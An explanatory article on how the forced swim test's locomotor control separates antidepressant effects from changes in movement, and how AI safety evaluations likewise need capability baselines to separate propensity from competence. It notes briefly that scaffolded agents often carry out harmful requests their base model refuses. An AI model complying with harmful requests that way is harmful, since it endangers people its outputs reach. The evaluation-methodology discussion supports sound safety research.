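# Separating changes in ability from changes in behaviour: the forced swim test's locomotor control and capability baselines in AI safety evaluations

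## What is the forced swim test, and what problem does it share with AI safety evaluations?

The forced swim test is a laboratory procedure for screening potential antidepressants in rats and mice. An experimenter puts the animal into a cylinder of water from which it cannot escape and measures how long it floats, making only the movements needed to keep its head above the surface. Researchers call this behaviour immobility, and they treat a drug that shortens it as a candidate antidepressant. But a drug can shorten immobility for reasons unrelated to depression. A stimulant, for instance, makes an animal move more in any setting. AI safety evaluations have a similar problem. A model that becomes less capable may complete fewer harmful tasks, and so score as safer, with no change in what it is inclined to do.

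### The procedure

Roger Porsolt and colleagues introduced the forced swim test in 1977 and 1978 as a drug screen. The animal tests of the time missed some drugs that worked in patients. Their 1978 paper, *Behavioural despair in rats*, reported positive results for two unusual antidepressants, iprindole and mianserin, and suggested that the method might find others that the older tests could not detect.

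The original apparatus was a Plexiglas cylinder 40 cm high and 18 cm across, holding water at 25°C, according to Rosas-Sánchez, German-Ponciano and Rodríguez-Landa (2022), in *Considerations of Pool Dimensions in the Forced Swim Test*. On the first day, a rat spent 15 minutes in the water. It swam vigorously at first, then mostly stopped moving. Twenty-four hours later the rat went back in for five minutes, and untreated animals floated for 75% of that time. The first swim, called the pre-exposure, makes immobility high and stable on the second day, according to the rat protocol in *Adult stress exposure blunts dopamine system hyperresponsivity in a neurodevelopmental rodent model* (2022). High immobility leaves plenty of room for a drug to lower it. In the 1977 work, the rats received the drug three times between the two swims, and the antidepressants then in use reduced immobility more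 at higher doses, according to *From Struggling (With) Screening Tests to Mouse Models of Depression‐Relevant Neurobehavioral States* (2026).

Mice usually swim only once, for six minutes, after receiving the drug. Experimenters ignore the first two minutes, when most mice are still swimming hard, and score the last four. The tank must be deep enough that a mouse cannot touch the bottom with its feet or tail. In *The Mouse Forced Swim Test*, Can and colleagues (2012) run up to five mice at a time, with dividers so that the animals cannot see one another, and score the session afterwards from video. In *Role of Nitric Oxide in the Antidepressant Effect of an Aqueous Extract* (2025), an observer who did not know which treatment each mouse had received noted its main behaviour at the end of every five-second interval, giving 48 observations per mouse over the four minutes.

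Many things besides drugs affect the result, including the cylinder's width and the strain of mouse. Mice float more in narrow cylinders, where their paws can reach the walls, than in wide ones. Can and colleagues found that untreated Black Swiss and FVB/NJ mice hardly float, so an antidepressant has almost no floating to reduce.

The test is cheap and quick, needs little equipment, and remains very common. Molendijk and de Kloet (2021), in *Forced swim stressor*, counted about 600 papers a year that used it, 59% of them with mice and 40% with rats. Porsolt read immobility as despair, but Hawkins and colleagues replied early on that a floating rat is sensibly saving energy, as de Kloet and Molendijk (2016) recount in *Coping with the Forced Swim Stressor*. A drug screen can work without settling which reading is right, provided that the drugs that reduce immobility are the ones that help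 patients.

### A score made of movement

Immobility is an absence of movement, so any drug that changes how much an animal moves can change it. Experimenters call this a confound, meaning something other than the property of interest that also changes the score and can be mistaken for that property. For this reason, the *Position paper* (2024) from NC3Rs, the British national centre for replacing, refining and reducing animal experiments, names general locomotion as a possible confound in the swim test.

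The untreated rat floats for 225 of its 300 seconds. Suppose an antidepressant reduces this to 150 seconds (figures from here on are invented). A stimulant with no antidepressant action could also reduce it to 150, because the rat would paddle more in the water just as it would run about more on dry land. The stimulant would then be a false positive, a positive result for a drug that lacks the property the screen is meant to detect.

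Sedatives have the opposite effect. A pure sedative might raise the same rat's immobility to 270 seconds, which would look like greater despair when the rat was only drowsy. A drug that both relieves depression and sedates is a worse problem for people looking for medicines. If the first effect cuts immobility by 75 seconds and the second adds 75 seconds back, the rat floats for 225 seconds, exactly as it did without the drug, and the laboratory drops a compound that works because of a false negative.

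The arithmetic fits on one line. Write the change in immobility as

ΔI = A + M

where A is the part that comes from antidepressant action and M the part that comes from a change in general movement. (Real drug effects need not add up so neatly, but the sum is enough to show the problem.) The swim test yields ΔI and nothing else. A fall of 75 seconds fits A = −75 with M = 0, and it fits A = 0 with M = −75 just as well. More rats, better cameras and stricter scoring all give a more precise ΔI, and none of them helps to divide it. For that the experimenter needs some separate information about M.

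Experiments have found drugs of both kinds. Porsolt and colleagues found in 1978 that stimulants reduced rats' immobility at doses that raised their general activity, and that major tranquilisers (an older name for antipsychotics) increased immobility. Steru and colleagues reported similar results in *The tail suspension test* (1985), which describes a related procedure in which a mouse hangs by its tail and the experimenter times how long it stays still. Stimulants and atropine shortened immobility, and the sedative diazepam lengthened it.

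However, a drug's class is a poor predictor of its effect on immobility. Anxiolytics, the drugs for anxiety, had no effect on immobility in the 1978 rats, but NC3Rs cites later experiments in which some anxiolytics and some antipsychotics reduced it. It is also not always obvious that a positive result is false. NC3Rs acknowledges as a complication that stimulants have improved mood in elderly patients and in patients receiving palliative care. Calling a result a false positive requires a standard outside the test, here the response of human patients, and that standard can also be unclear.

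Can and colleagues therefore advise checking every result against a separate measure of locomotor activity, or how much the animal moves in general. The usual choice is the open field test, which measures its movements in an empty arena.

### Capability and propensity

AI safety evaluations are tests that estimate how likely an AI system is to cause harm. Many test language models, the programs behind chatbots. A growing number test agents, which are language models running inside additional software, called a scaffold, that lets them use tools such as a web browser and work through a task in many steps. The result is usually a number, called the safety score here, and a higher score means safer.

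Such a score comes from behaviour, which depends on both a model's capabilities and its propensities. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) distinguishes the two. A model has the capability to do something if it would usually succeed if it tried, barring unfavourable conditions. Its propensities are what it tends to do when it is able to do several things.

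A driver who has never had a speeding fine may be a careful person with a fast car, or a reckless person with a van that can barely reach the speed limit. The two drivers differ in capability (top speed) and propensity (caution), but their records stay the same until the reckless driver gets a faster van. For language models, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that knows how to instruct someone in making a biological weapon but refrains from doing so. Another model might give no instructions only because it doesn't know how. If an evaluator asks both models for instructions and counts the usable answers, both score zero.

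In principle, researchers could settle the matter by looking inside the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young allow for this by sorting safety assessments according to whether they target a capability or a propensity and whether the evidence is internal or behavioural. But they judge that researchers do not yet understand model internals well enough for rigorous safety evaluation, and that practically all useful assessments are behavioural for now. Pharmacologists are in roughly the same position, since they cannot measure a rat's mood directly and have to use the time it spends floating as a proxy.

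### The parallel

The correspondence runs as follows.

| | Forced swim test | AI safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What the experimenter changes | The drug the animal receives | The model: new training, a new scaffold, a new version |
| The score | Immobility | The safety score |
| What the score should reveal | Antidepressant action | Propensity to do harm |
| The confound | A change in locomotor activity | A change in competence |

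The change in a safety score, ΔS, is likewise a sum, ΔS = P + C, where P comes from a change in propensity and C from a change in competence. The evaluation measures only ΔS. A separate measurement of competence, called a capability baseline, would help to separate the two parts, as the open field test does for the rat.

False positives in the swim test come from increased activity, whereas in an evaluation that counts completed harmful tasks they come from reduced competence. For example, an agent that has become worse at operating a browser may fail to send a fraudulent email, which raises its safety score. The AI counterpart of a stimulant is therefore a change that damages the model. The counterpart of a sedating antidepressant is safety training that makes a model less willing to do harm but better at the harm it still attempts. These two effects can cancel, making effective training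 look useless.

In other evaluations the effect reverses again, because giving the safe answer takes some skill. Many safety tests are questionnaires. One item that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young reproduce casts the model as a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained. A model has to understand the question before it can pick the safe action. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that tests of this type can be read as measuring how well a model predicts human ethical judgments, a reading that escapes their criticisms. But on that reading the test measures an ability, so a more competent model would score as safer even if its propensities were the same.

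C can be large enough to matter, judging by two results that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite for another purpose. A simple scaffold raised success at Game of 24, a mathematical puzzle, from about 7% to as much as 74%. On a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, a different scaffold raised the share of OpenAI's o1-preview solutions that beat the median human from 13.6% to 59.1%. These are old models and harmless tasks, but only the software around the model changed. Scaffolds can also shift propensity. Agents often carry out harmful requests that the same language model usually refuses without a scaffold. If a safety score drops after an evaluator adds a scaffold, the model may therefore have become more willing to carry out harmful requests, more able to, or both.

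Whether competence counts as a confound depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define safety broadly, as not posing relevant dangers, and by that definition an agent too inept to do damage is safe for now. Someone deciding whether to release that agent tomorrow, as it is, can reasonably rely on the safety score. Competence becomes a confound when the evaluator is asking about disposition, for example whether safety training made the model less inclined to do harm, or whether a good score will hold after the next improvement in ability. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young expect questions about disposition to grow in importance, because limits on capability prevent dangerous behaviour less and less.

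Drug studies assign animals to treatments at random, whereas AI safety evaluations have no such random assignment, and this difference affects any conclusion drawn from comparing the two fields. Can and colleagues, for example, usually draw the mice for a session from a single home cage, which lets them randomise and counterbalance treatments among cage-mates. With enough animals, the groups start out alike on average in temperament, fitness and traits nobody measured, so a difference in immobility larger than chance would produce must come from the drug. Randomisation does not remove the locomotor confound, because the drug itself causes the extra movement, but it leaves the experimenter with only the drug's own effects to separate.

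Many AI comparisons lack that guarantee because the models, often from different companies, differ in size, training data, safety training and scaffold all at once. Nobody assigned these features at random, and developers who spend more on one may well spend more on the others. If the more capable model also has the better safety score, its capability may have produced the score, or the company that could afford the capability may also have paid for more careful safety training. An evaluator can get much closer to the drug study by changing one thing about a single model and testing it before and after. This has one advantage over the drug study, because two copies of a model are identical until the change, while mice differ from one another from the start.

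## How do laboratories stop a stimulant from passing as an antidepressant?

Laboratories give the same drug to animals on dry land and measure how much they move. Slattery and Cryan (2012), in *Using the rat forced swim test to assess antidepressant-like activity in rodents*, count a fall in immobility as an antidepressant-like effect if general locomotor activity does not rise. Researchers say "antidepressant-like" when an effect resembles that of known antidepressants, because healthy laboratory rats are not depressed patients. Some laboratories also record what the animal does when it isn't floating, because different drugs make rats active in different ways.

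### Running the control

Wu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Antidepressant-like activity of oroxylin A in mice models of depression*, followed the usual steps with oroxylin A, a compound from the root of a skullcap plant. They chose four doses from earlier studies, ranging from 1 to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. Other mice received either the existing antidepressant paroxetine or an injection with no drug. Thirty minutes after a single injection, each mouse went through one test: the forced swim, the tail suspension test or the open field. With six treatments, three tests and 12 mice per group, the experiment took 216 mice. Separate groups require more mice, but they avoid testing a mouse in the open field just after a swim, when it may be cold and tired and may not explore normally.

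The activity test has to use the same dose and timing as the swim test. In *Active behaviors in the rat forced swimming test*, Detke, Rickels and Lucki (1995) gave each drug 23.5 hours, five hours and one hour before the swim, and followed the same schedule before the activity test. If a laboratory instead measured activity six hours after the last injection, a short-acting stimulant might have worn off, and the activity test would not detect its effect. However, Detke and colleagues checked each antidepressant's effect on activity only at the dose that had worked best in the swim test.

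Wu and colleagues' open field was an arena one metre square, with walls 45 cm high and a floor divided into 25 squares. Each mouse spent five minutes there in dim light while an observer who did not know its treatment counted the squares it crossed. Detke and colleagues counted rats' movements automatically for 30 minutes in activity cages. Two light beams crossed each cage, and a computer counted a movement only when a rat broke one beam and then the other, which meant it had walked about 15 cm. Some laboratories match the timing more closely to the swim test. In *Design, Sustainable Synthesis and Biological Evaluation of a Novel Dual α2A/5-HT7 Receptor Antagonist*, the activity count for mice covers the second to the sixth minute, the same four minutes that are scored in the swim test.

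Oroxylin A reduced immobility in the forced swim test by about 22% at 2 mg/kg and 34% at 5 mg/kg, and the larger reduction was comparable to paroxetine's. In the open field test, which measures movement, the number of squares crossed did not differ significantly among the six groups. Wu and colleagues concluded that extra movement did not explain the reduced immobility and that the compound had antidepressant potential.

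### Reading the two results together

Immobility and general activity can each fall, rise or stay the same, which gives nine combinations.

| Immobility in the water | Activity on dry land | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Unchanged | Antidepressant-like effect |
| Falls | Falls | Antidepressant-like effect in a drug that may also sedate |
| Falls | Rises | Possible false positive, since stimulation could explain it |
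| Unchanged | Unchanged | No effect found |
| Unchanged | Rises | Stimulation with no antidepressant-like effect |
| Unchanged | Falls | Unclear, since sedation could cancel an antidepressant-like effect |
| Rises | Falls | Sedation could explain it |
| Rises | Unchanged | More passive behaviour in the water, as after some kinds of stress |
| Rises | Rises | More passive behaviour in the water, which stimulation cannot explain |

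Amphetamine is the standard example of a drug that reduces immobility while increasing activity. Wieland and Lucki (1990), in *Antidepressant-like activity of 5-HT1A agonists*, found both effects in rats at 2 mg/kg. Such a result leaves open whether the drug has an antidepressant action, because the extra movement could account for all of the fall in immobility or only some of it. The usual next step is to look for a lower dose that still reduces immobility without changing activity.

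A fall in both immobility and open field activity counts in a drug's favour. *Antidepressant-Like Effect of Lipid Extract of Channa striatus* reports that an extract from the snakehead fish lowered both in rats that had recently given birth. The drop in activity suggested sedation, but imipramine and desipramine, two long-established antidepressants, had also lowered both measures in earlier experiments, as had several other drugs. The paper cites those findings to defend its own result.

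### Porsolt's argument

Laboratories accept such results because of a finding from 1978. In *Behavioural despair in rats*, Porsolt and colleagues reported that various antidepressants reduced rats' immobility in the water at doses that also reduced their movement in an open field. Stimulants made them move more in both places.

A drug that reduces immobility even though it makes animals sluggish gives stronger evidence of an antidepressant effect than one that leaves activity unchanged. The change in immobility is ΔI = A + M, where A is the part from antidepressant action and M is the part from general movement. Sluggish animals should float more, so M is positive. If immobility falls by 75 seconds and sluggishness alone would have added 30 (both figures are invented), then A = ΔI − M = −75 − 30 = −105 seconds. The experimenter doesn't need to know the size of M, because any positive value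 means that the antidepressant action reduced immobility by more than the 75 seconds measured.

When activity appears unchanged, the argument depends on M being close to zero, but testing a few animals in an arena gives only a rough estimate of M and could miss a small rise in activity. If the true M were −20, the antidepressant part would be 55 seconds instead of 75, and if M were −75, there would be none. With Porsolt's pattern, the argument depends only on the sign of M, which is hard to get wrong when activity drops a lot.

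Antidepressants can cut activity by more than half. In the activity cages of Detke and colleagues, control rats made an average of 65.7 crossings in half an hour, while rats on fluoxetine (the drug in Prozac) made 20.3 and rats on paroxetine made 26.3. Maprotiline, an older antidepressant, cut crossings from 54.6 to 19.4 in a comparison with its own controls. Each drug group had eight rats, and the doses were the ones that had worked best in the swim test. A fourth antidepressant, sertraline, left crossings unchanged, at 54.3, so only the weaker argument applies to it. Both arguments assume that movement on dry land reliably indicates movement in water, which is open to doubt.

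The same reasoning applies to an AI evaluation that counts completed harmful tasks. If safety training reduced that count while the model became better at similar harmless tasks, a loss of competence could not explain the drop.

### Separating the effects by dose

Some antidepressants are also stimulants, and Porsolt's pattern cannot rule out stimulation as the reason they reduce immobility. Steru and colleagues addressed this problem in *The tail suspension test* by comparing doses. Nomifensine, an antidepressant that increases movement, reduced their mice's immobility from 90.5 seconds to 59.4 at only 0.06 mg/kg. In earlier work, only clearly larger doses had stimulated general movement. M should therefore be near zero at the small dose, and the fall in immobility needs another explanation.

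Steru and colleagues made the same argument as Porsolt about sedating antidepressants. Amitriptyline and mianserin reduced immobility at doses already known to make animals less active. Mianserin also seems to have given a false negative at the highest dose. Middle doses cut immobility from 86 seconds to about 45, but at the highest dose it was 59, which was not significantly different from the controls. Steru and colleagues suggested that sedation was masking the drug's effect.

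A further check used a modified form of imipramine that hardly enters the brain. Ordinary imipramine reduced immobility to about 20 seconds at 32 mg/kg. The modified form had no significant effect at any dose, although the highest dose killed three of ten mice. Imipramine therefore seems to reduce immobility by acting on the brain rather than on the muscles or the rest of the body.

Amphetamine's effect on immobility depends on the dose. At 0.25 mg/kg, immobility rose from 97 seconds to 126, but at 2 mg/kg it fell to 29. Steru and colleagues pointed out that low doses can make animals less active and perhaps more anxious, so the mice may have been freezing. A laboratory that measured immobility at one dose and activity at another could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

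A weakness of Steru and colleagues' paper is that they did not measure locomotor activity themselves. They took the sedating and stimulating doses from earlier publications, and a dose that stimulates one strain of mouse may have little effect on another. They said that the tail suspension test separates antidepressant effects from stimulant effects only when a laboratory also measures activity. NC3Rs also notes that C57BL/6 mice can climb their own tails during the test, which makes their results unreliable. Wu and colleagues used this strain when they tested oroxylin A with tail suspension.

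### Drugs with known effects

A reference treatment is one whose effect is already known, and experimenters use it to check that a test responds to the right thing. Paroxetine had this role in the oroxylin A experiment. If paroxetine had failed to reduce immobility, a failure by oroxylin A would have meant nothing, since the fault might have been in the tank, the strain or the scoring. Among the conditions that NSW Department of Primary Industries' *The forced swim test in rats and mice* (2022) quotes from an earlier review is that each laboratory validate its own protocol with at least one "gold standard" antidepressant. (A change to a model with a known effect could do the same for an AI evaluation.)

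Reference treatments need not be drugs. Porsolt and colleagues found in 1978 that electroconvulsive shock, a treatment for severe depression, also reduced immobility in rats. Drugs and electric shock share few side effects, so a test that detects both is less likely to be responding to a peculiarity of one family of drugs.

Testing a known antidepressant, however, shows only whether the swim test detects antidepressants. Experimenters also have to try stimulants and sedatives to see whether they produce misleading results. Hibicke and Nichols (2022), in *Validation of the forced swim test in Drosophila*, did this with a fruit fly version of the test. They fed the flies one of three drugs for five days: methamphetamine, a stimulant; alpha-methyltyrosine, which acts as a sedative by depleting dopamine and related chemicals; or citalopram, a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI). SSRIs,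 which also include fluoxetine, paroxetine and sertraline, are antidepressants that keep nerve cells from reabsorbing the chemical messenger serotonin.

To measure general activity, Hibicke and Nichols kept each fly in a narrow tube and counted how often it broke an infrared beam on the fifth day. They used 16 males and 16 females per treatment, minus any that died. For the swim test, they filmed each fly for five minutes in a small well of weak detergent solution. They gave each treatment to seven batches of 16 males and seven batches of 16 females, and counted each batch's average as one data point, so each group of 112 flies had a sample size of seven. After the test, they flicked each fly onto a paper towel and excluded any that could not walk away, so that drowned flies would not count as immobile.

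Methamphetamine made both sexes more active in the tubes, and alpha-methyltyrosine made both less active. Neither drug significantly changed any measure in the swim test. In males, citalopram reduced immobility and the number of times they stopped moving in the swim test, without raising their activity in the tubes. Females on citalopram took longer to stop for the first time, but their total immobility did not fall significantly.

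Hibicke and Nichols concluded that behaviour in the fly swim test is separate from general activity. Their results support this, and the fly test separates the two better than the rodent test, in which amphetamine reduces immobility. But they tested only one dose of the stimulant and one of the sedative, and with seven data points per group, a modest effect might not have reached significance.

Hibicke and Nichols also report the citalopram dose inconsistently. They measured activity at 0.3, 1.0 and 2.5 millimolar and chose 1.0 for the swim test because it was the highest of these that left activity unchanged. (At 2.5, females became less active.) The methods section gives 1.0, but the captions to the swim test results give 3.0. This may be a slip, because 3.0 was the concentration of alpha-methyltyrosine. If 3.0 is correct, though, they gave the flies a dose whose effect on activity they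 had not measured.

### An awkward result with psilocybin

Hibicke and Nichols then used the fly test on psilocybin, the psychedelic compound in magic mushrooms, which has relieved depression in clinical trials. The flies ate it for one day, at 0.03 or 3.5 millimolar, then ate ordinary food for four days. In males, the low dose reduced immobility about as much as five days of citalopram, and the high dose reduced it about twice as much. Females did not respond.

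Both doses also made males more active in the tubes. Amphetamine produces the same combination in rats, and the usual rule treats it as a possible false positive. Hibicke and Nichols don't mention the increased activity in their abstract, but they discuss it in the paper and give two reasons for not applying the rule.

One safeguard is timing. In an ordinary swim test the animal has received the drug within the past 24 hours, but these flies had been off psilocybin for four days, so direct stimulation by the drug is less likely. A single day of feeding on the drug could still have made the flies more active in general, and a lasting increase in activity would confound the swim test as much as a brief one.

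The other reason is that males of this strain were already unusually immobile compared with females and with males of another strain. Psilocybin may have brought them closer to normal both in the water and out of it. Hibicke and Nichols support this explanation with a separate experiment, in which five days of continuous low-dose psilocybin made males less active. They reasonably conclude that the drug is not simply a stimulant, but the flies in the swim test had received it for one day, which made males more active.

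The experiment cannot distinguish their explanation from a lasting stimulant effect, which would produce the same two results. Their explanation could still be right, since someone whose depression lifts may well move about more, and an antidepressant that worked this way would fail the locomotor control. The activity data are not entirely consistent, however. When Hibicke and Nichols compared the two strains earlier in the paper, low-dose psilocybin did not raise activity in males of the strain they went on to use, which was one of their reasons for choosing it.

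### Scoring swimming and climbing

Traditional scoring records only whether the animal is floating. Detke and colleagues also recorded what it did when it wasn't floating. Every five seconds during the five-minute test, an observer who did not know the treatment classed a rat as immobile, swimming, climbing or diving, which gave 60 observations per rat. Diving was too rare to be useful. Swimming meant moving around the cylinder more than the rat needed to keep its head above water, and climbing meant working the forepaws in and out of the water, usually against the wall.

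All five antidepressants tested this way reduced immobility, but they increased different kinds of activity. Desipramine and maprotiline, which mainly block the reuptake of noradrenaline, another of the brain's chemical messengers, increased climbing. The SSRIs fluoxetine, sertraline and paroxetine increased swimming and left climbing about the same. 8-OH-DPAT, a compound that activates one type of serotonin receptor, did the same. At its highest dose, swimming rose from 14 observations to 26 and immobility fell from 25 to 16.

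These results helped explain why several reviews had classed SSRIs, which work in patients, as false negatives in the rat swim test. Detke and colleagues suspected that the scoring was at fault. Swimming is gentler than climbing and easier to mistake for floating, and two observers agreed less closely about it (a correlation of 0.81, against 0.97 for climbing). An observer who scores gentle swimming as immobility will miss the effect of a drug that replaces floating with swimming.

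Shallow water may have added to the problem. Porsolt's rats swam in 15 cm of water and could touch the bottom with their feet, while Detke and colleagues used 30 cm. Detke and Lucki (1995), in *Detection of serotonergic and noradrenergic antidepressants in the rat forced swimming test*, compared the two depths and found that fluoxetine and desipramine had larger effects in the deeper water.

A later experiment, reported in *Serotonergic mediation of the effects of fluoxetine, but not desipramine* (1999), tested the link with serotonin by giving rats a substance that depletes it two and three days before the swim. Fluoxetine then no longer reduced immobility or increased swimming, but desipramine still reduced immobility and increased climbing. The two kinds of drug therefore reduce immobility through at least partly different mechanisms, which cannot be told apart from the immobility score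 alone.

The activity test is still needed with the finer scoring. When Detke and colleagues gave rats amphetamine, immobility fell from 26 observations to 2 and climbing rose from 14 to 45, with no reliable change in swimming. The antidepressant desipramine changes the same behaviours in the same directions, so a rat that climbs more may have received either an antidepressant or a stimulant. The activity cage distinguishes the two drugs because amphetamine increases crossings and desipramine reduces them. A rise in swimming is better evidence of an antidepressant, since amphetamine did not cause one. But Detke and colleagues had tried only three drugs that were not antidepressants, and they warned that many more would have to be tested before anyone could be sure how well the new scoring screens them out.

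## How well does the locomotor control work?

Measuring locomotor activity identifies stimulants such as amphetamine. Several other kinds of drug also shorten immobility without being antidepressants, and the control misses many of them because they leave activity on dry land unchanged or lower it. The control can also cast doubt on a real antidepressant that makes animals more active. Laboratories often test too few animals to rule out an increase in activity large enough to affect the swim test.

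### False positives with and without extra movement

In *Coping with the Forced Swim Stressor*, de Kloet and Molendijk list amphetamine, benzodiazepines, barbiturates, muscimol (which mimics the brain's main calming messenger) and anticholinergics (which block the messenger acetylcholine) as false positives. In *Learned immobility is also involved in the forced swimming test in mice* (1999), Parra, Vinader-Caerols and colleagues add opiates, nootropics (drugs meant to improve memory or thinking) and anisomycin, an antibiotic that stops cells from making proteins. Some antipsychotics are also false positives.

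| Drug | What an activity test would probably show |
|---|---|
| Stimulants | A rise, if the dose matches and the groups are large enough |
| Anticholinergics | Perhaps a rise, but a drug that worked by impairing memory need not cause one |
| Benzodiazepines and barbiturates | No change or a fall, since both can sedate |
| Antipsychotics | No change or a fall |
| Anisomycin | Probably no rise, if it works by blocking memory |
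| Opiates and nootropics | Different results for different drugs and doses |

The antipsychotics are the best documented of these. Kołaczkowski, Mierzejewski and colleagues (2014), in *Antipsychotic, antidepressant, and cognitive-impairment properties of antipsychotics*, gave eight antipsychotics to rats in groups of seven or eight. Seven of the drugs reduced immobility at one or more doses, by 7% to 14%, while the antidepressant imipramine reduced it by 25%. All eight drugs reduced general activity at some dose.

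Haloperidol, risperidone, aripiprazole, lurasidone and asenapine reduced immobility at doses too low to change activity significantly, which laboratories usually read as an antidepressant-like effect. Clozapine and olanzapine each lowered immobility and activity at the same dose, a pattern Porsolt treated as strong evidence for an antidepressant. The drop in activity rules out a general increase in movement as the explanation, but a drug can reduce immobility for other reasons.

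Some of these results may be true positives. Kołaczkowski and colleagues point out that doctors add olanzapine, risperidone or aripiprazole to an antidepressant for treatment-resistant depression, and that clozapine is among the most effective antipsychotics at reducing suicidality. Haloperidol is a clearer false positive, although its effect was the smallest of the seven.

### Real antidepressants that raise activity

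Bupropion is an established antidepressant that slows the reuptake of dopamine and noradrenaline. In *Marine Inspired 2-(5-Halo-1H-indol-3-yl)-N,N-dimethylethanamines as Modulators of Serotonin Receptors*, Ibrahim, El-Alfy and colleagues (2017) gave mice bupropion, desipramine and fluoxetine as reference drugs. All three reduced immobility, and the effect grew with the dose. Desipramine and fluoxetine also made the mice less active on dry land, but bupropion made them more active. *Energizing effects of bupropion on effortful behaviors in mice* also reports more swimming and climbing in the water after bupropion.

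A laboratory that followed the usual rule would treat bupropion, like amphetamine, as a possible false positive. Testing lower doses might reveal one that reduced immobility without raising activity, as with nomifensine, but if no dose did so, the laboratory would reject an effective antidepressant.

Amphetamine-like drugs are a harder case. According to NC3Rs, some of the elderly and palliative patients whose mood improved on stimulants were not also taking a conventional antidepressant, though improved mood is not the same as recovery from depression. Any extra activity may have been a side effect of the drug, a result of the better mood or part of its cause. The equation ΔI = A + M treats antidepressant action (A) and general movement (M) as separate contributions. If a drug relieves depression partly by making people more active, removing M also removes some of the benefit. Male flies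 that became more active after psilocybin raised the same difficulty.

A rise in activity is therefore a reason for more tests, and a weak reason for rejecting a drug outright.

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Most published uses of the control end with a statement that the drug did not significantly change activity. *Structural Features and Potent Antidepressant Effects of Total Sterols and β-sitosterol* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2016) is typical. The researchers injected mice with beta-sitosterol they had extracted from a brown seaweed, and immobility fell from 129.6 seconds to between 55 and 79 seconds, depending on the dose. In a five-minute open field test, control mice crossed 32.61 ± 13.5 lines and treated mice crossed 33.99 ± 12.8. The researchers concluded that altered movement had not caused the fall in immobility.

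How well those crossings support the conclusion depends on what the ± figures mean. The paper labels them as standard errors, which measure the precision of an average, but they are probably standard deviations, which measure how much individual mice differ. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size. In the same test, control mice reared up on their hind legs 7.73 ± 8.9 times. The 8.9 cannot be a standard error, because the standard error of counts, which are never negative, cannot exceed their average. Even if one mouse did all the rearing, the standard error would only equal the average.

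The group size is also doubtful. Zhao and colleagues report eight mice per group, but the average of eight whole numbers must be a multiple of 0.125. The reported averages, 32.61 and 33.99, are not, and the nearest possible values are 32.625 and 34. Either the averages contain errors or the groups did not have eight mice. The text also gives a single average for beta-sitosterol without stating the dose, although the swim test used three doses.

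Taking eight mice per group and standard deviations as given, the treated mice made 1.38 more crossings on average, and the standard error of that difference is

√(13.5²/8 + 12.8²/8) ≈ 6.6 crossings.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −12.7 to +15.5 crossings (2.14 standard errors either side). This is the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, so beta-sitosterol could have reduced activity by 39% or raised it by 48%. (If the figures really were standard errors, the interval would run from −38.5 to +41.3, which includes a doubling of activity.) The experiment cannot show whether a 48% rise would be enough to produce the fall in immobility.

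With groups this small and mice this variable, a true rise of 20% would reach significance only about one time in seven. The rise would have to be about 60% for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Groups of eight are often adequate for the swim test, where effects are very large. *Effect size, sample size and power of forced swim test assays* covers 77 antidepressant tests in mice from 16 articles. On average, established antidepressants changed immobility by 2.45 standard deviations, and the compounds being tested changed it by 1.67. For Zhao and colleagues' mice, a 20% change in crossings is only half a standard deviation. A laboratory that uses the same number of animals for both tests will usually detect the hoped-for effect on immobility but will often miss a moderate change in locomotor activity.

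Laboratories also have little incentive to improve the activity test, because a small, noisy experiment is more likely to give the non-significant result they want. Only one of the 16 articles mentioned statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Ramos-Hryb, Bahor and colleagues found no sample-size calculation in any of the 20 studies in their pilot review (*Protocol for a systematic review and meta-analysis of data from preclinical studies*, 2019).

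A locomotor test can easily miss a stimulant such as caffeine. In *Caffeine enhances the antidepressant-like activity of common antidepressant drugs*, 5 mg/kg of caffeine increased the distance mice travelled by 4%, 22% and 21% in three experiments, but none of these increases was statistically significant. In one of those experiments, desipramine reduced the distance by 30%, which was not significant either.

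### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test asks whether a difference is smaller than a margin that the experimenter fixes in advance. A laboratory might decide, for example, that a change in activity of less than 20% is too small to matter. For Zhao and colleagues' mice that would be 6.5 crossings in either direction. The usual procedure is to calculate a 90% confidence interval and to claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. (This amounts to two tests, one against a large rise and one against a large fall, each with a 5% error rate.)

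For beta-sitosterol, the 90% interval runs from −10.2 to +13.0 crossings, so the data do not establish equivalence. With mice as variable as these, a laboratory would need about 70 per group to have an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test, even if the drug had no effect on activity. A laboratory worried only about false positives could test the upper limit alone, since a fall in activity cannot explain reduced immobility. It would then need about 50 per group. Measuring each mouse before and after the drug might reduce the number needed, because each animal would serve as its own comparison.

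The margin is harder to choose than the number of mice. The 20% in this example is arbitrary. To justify a figure, a laboratory could give a stimulant at increasing doses and find the smallest rise in activity on land that comes with a fall in immobility in water. It would then have to assume that the two effects are related in the same way for the new drug.

### Movement on dry land and in water

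An animal in an open field can rest whenever it likes and faces only mild stress, while an animal in the swim test cannot escape the water and has a strong hormonal stress response. If general activity were a stable trait across both settings, animals that moved more in the open field should float less in the swim test. Studies that measured both in the same animals disagree about whether they do.

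The largest study, *Individual Differences in Male Rats in a Behavioral Test Battery* (Feyissa, Aher and colleagues, 2017), put 162 untreated rats through five tests at one-week intervals. Three measures of movement in the open field correlated with immobility in the swim test at only −0.03 or −0.04. With so many rats, this rules out anything beyond a weak correlation. The rats' immobility scores were unstable, with a correlation of only 0.35 between two successive days. Noise of that size weakens any correlation, but the link would still be very weak after allowing for it.

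As expected, the 72 young rats in Sterley, Howells and Russell's *Effects of early life trauma are dependent on genetic predisposition* (2011) floated less if they had travelled further in a dry maze three days earlier, with a correlation of −0.45. But half the rats came from a hyperactive strain that also floated less than the other strain. Mixing two such strains can produce a correlation even if activity and floating are unrelated within each strain.

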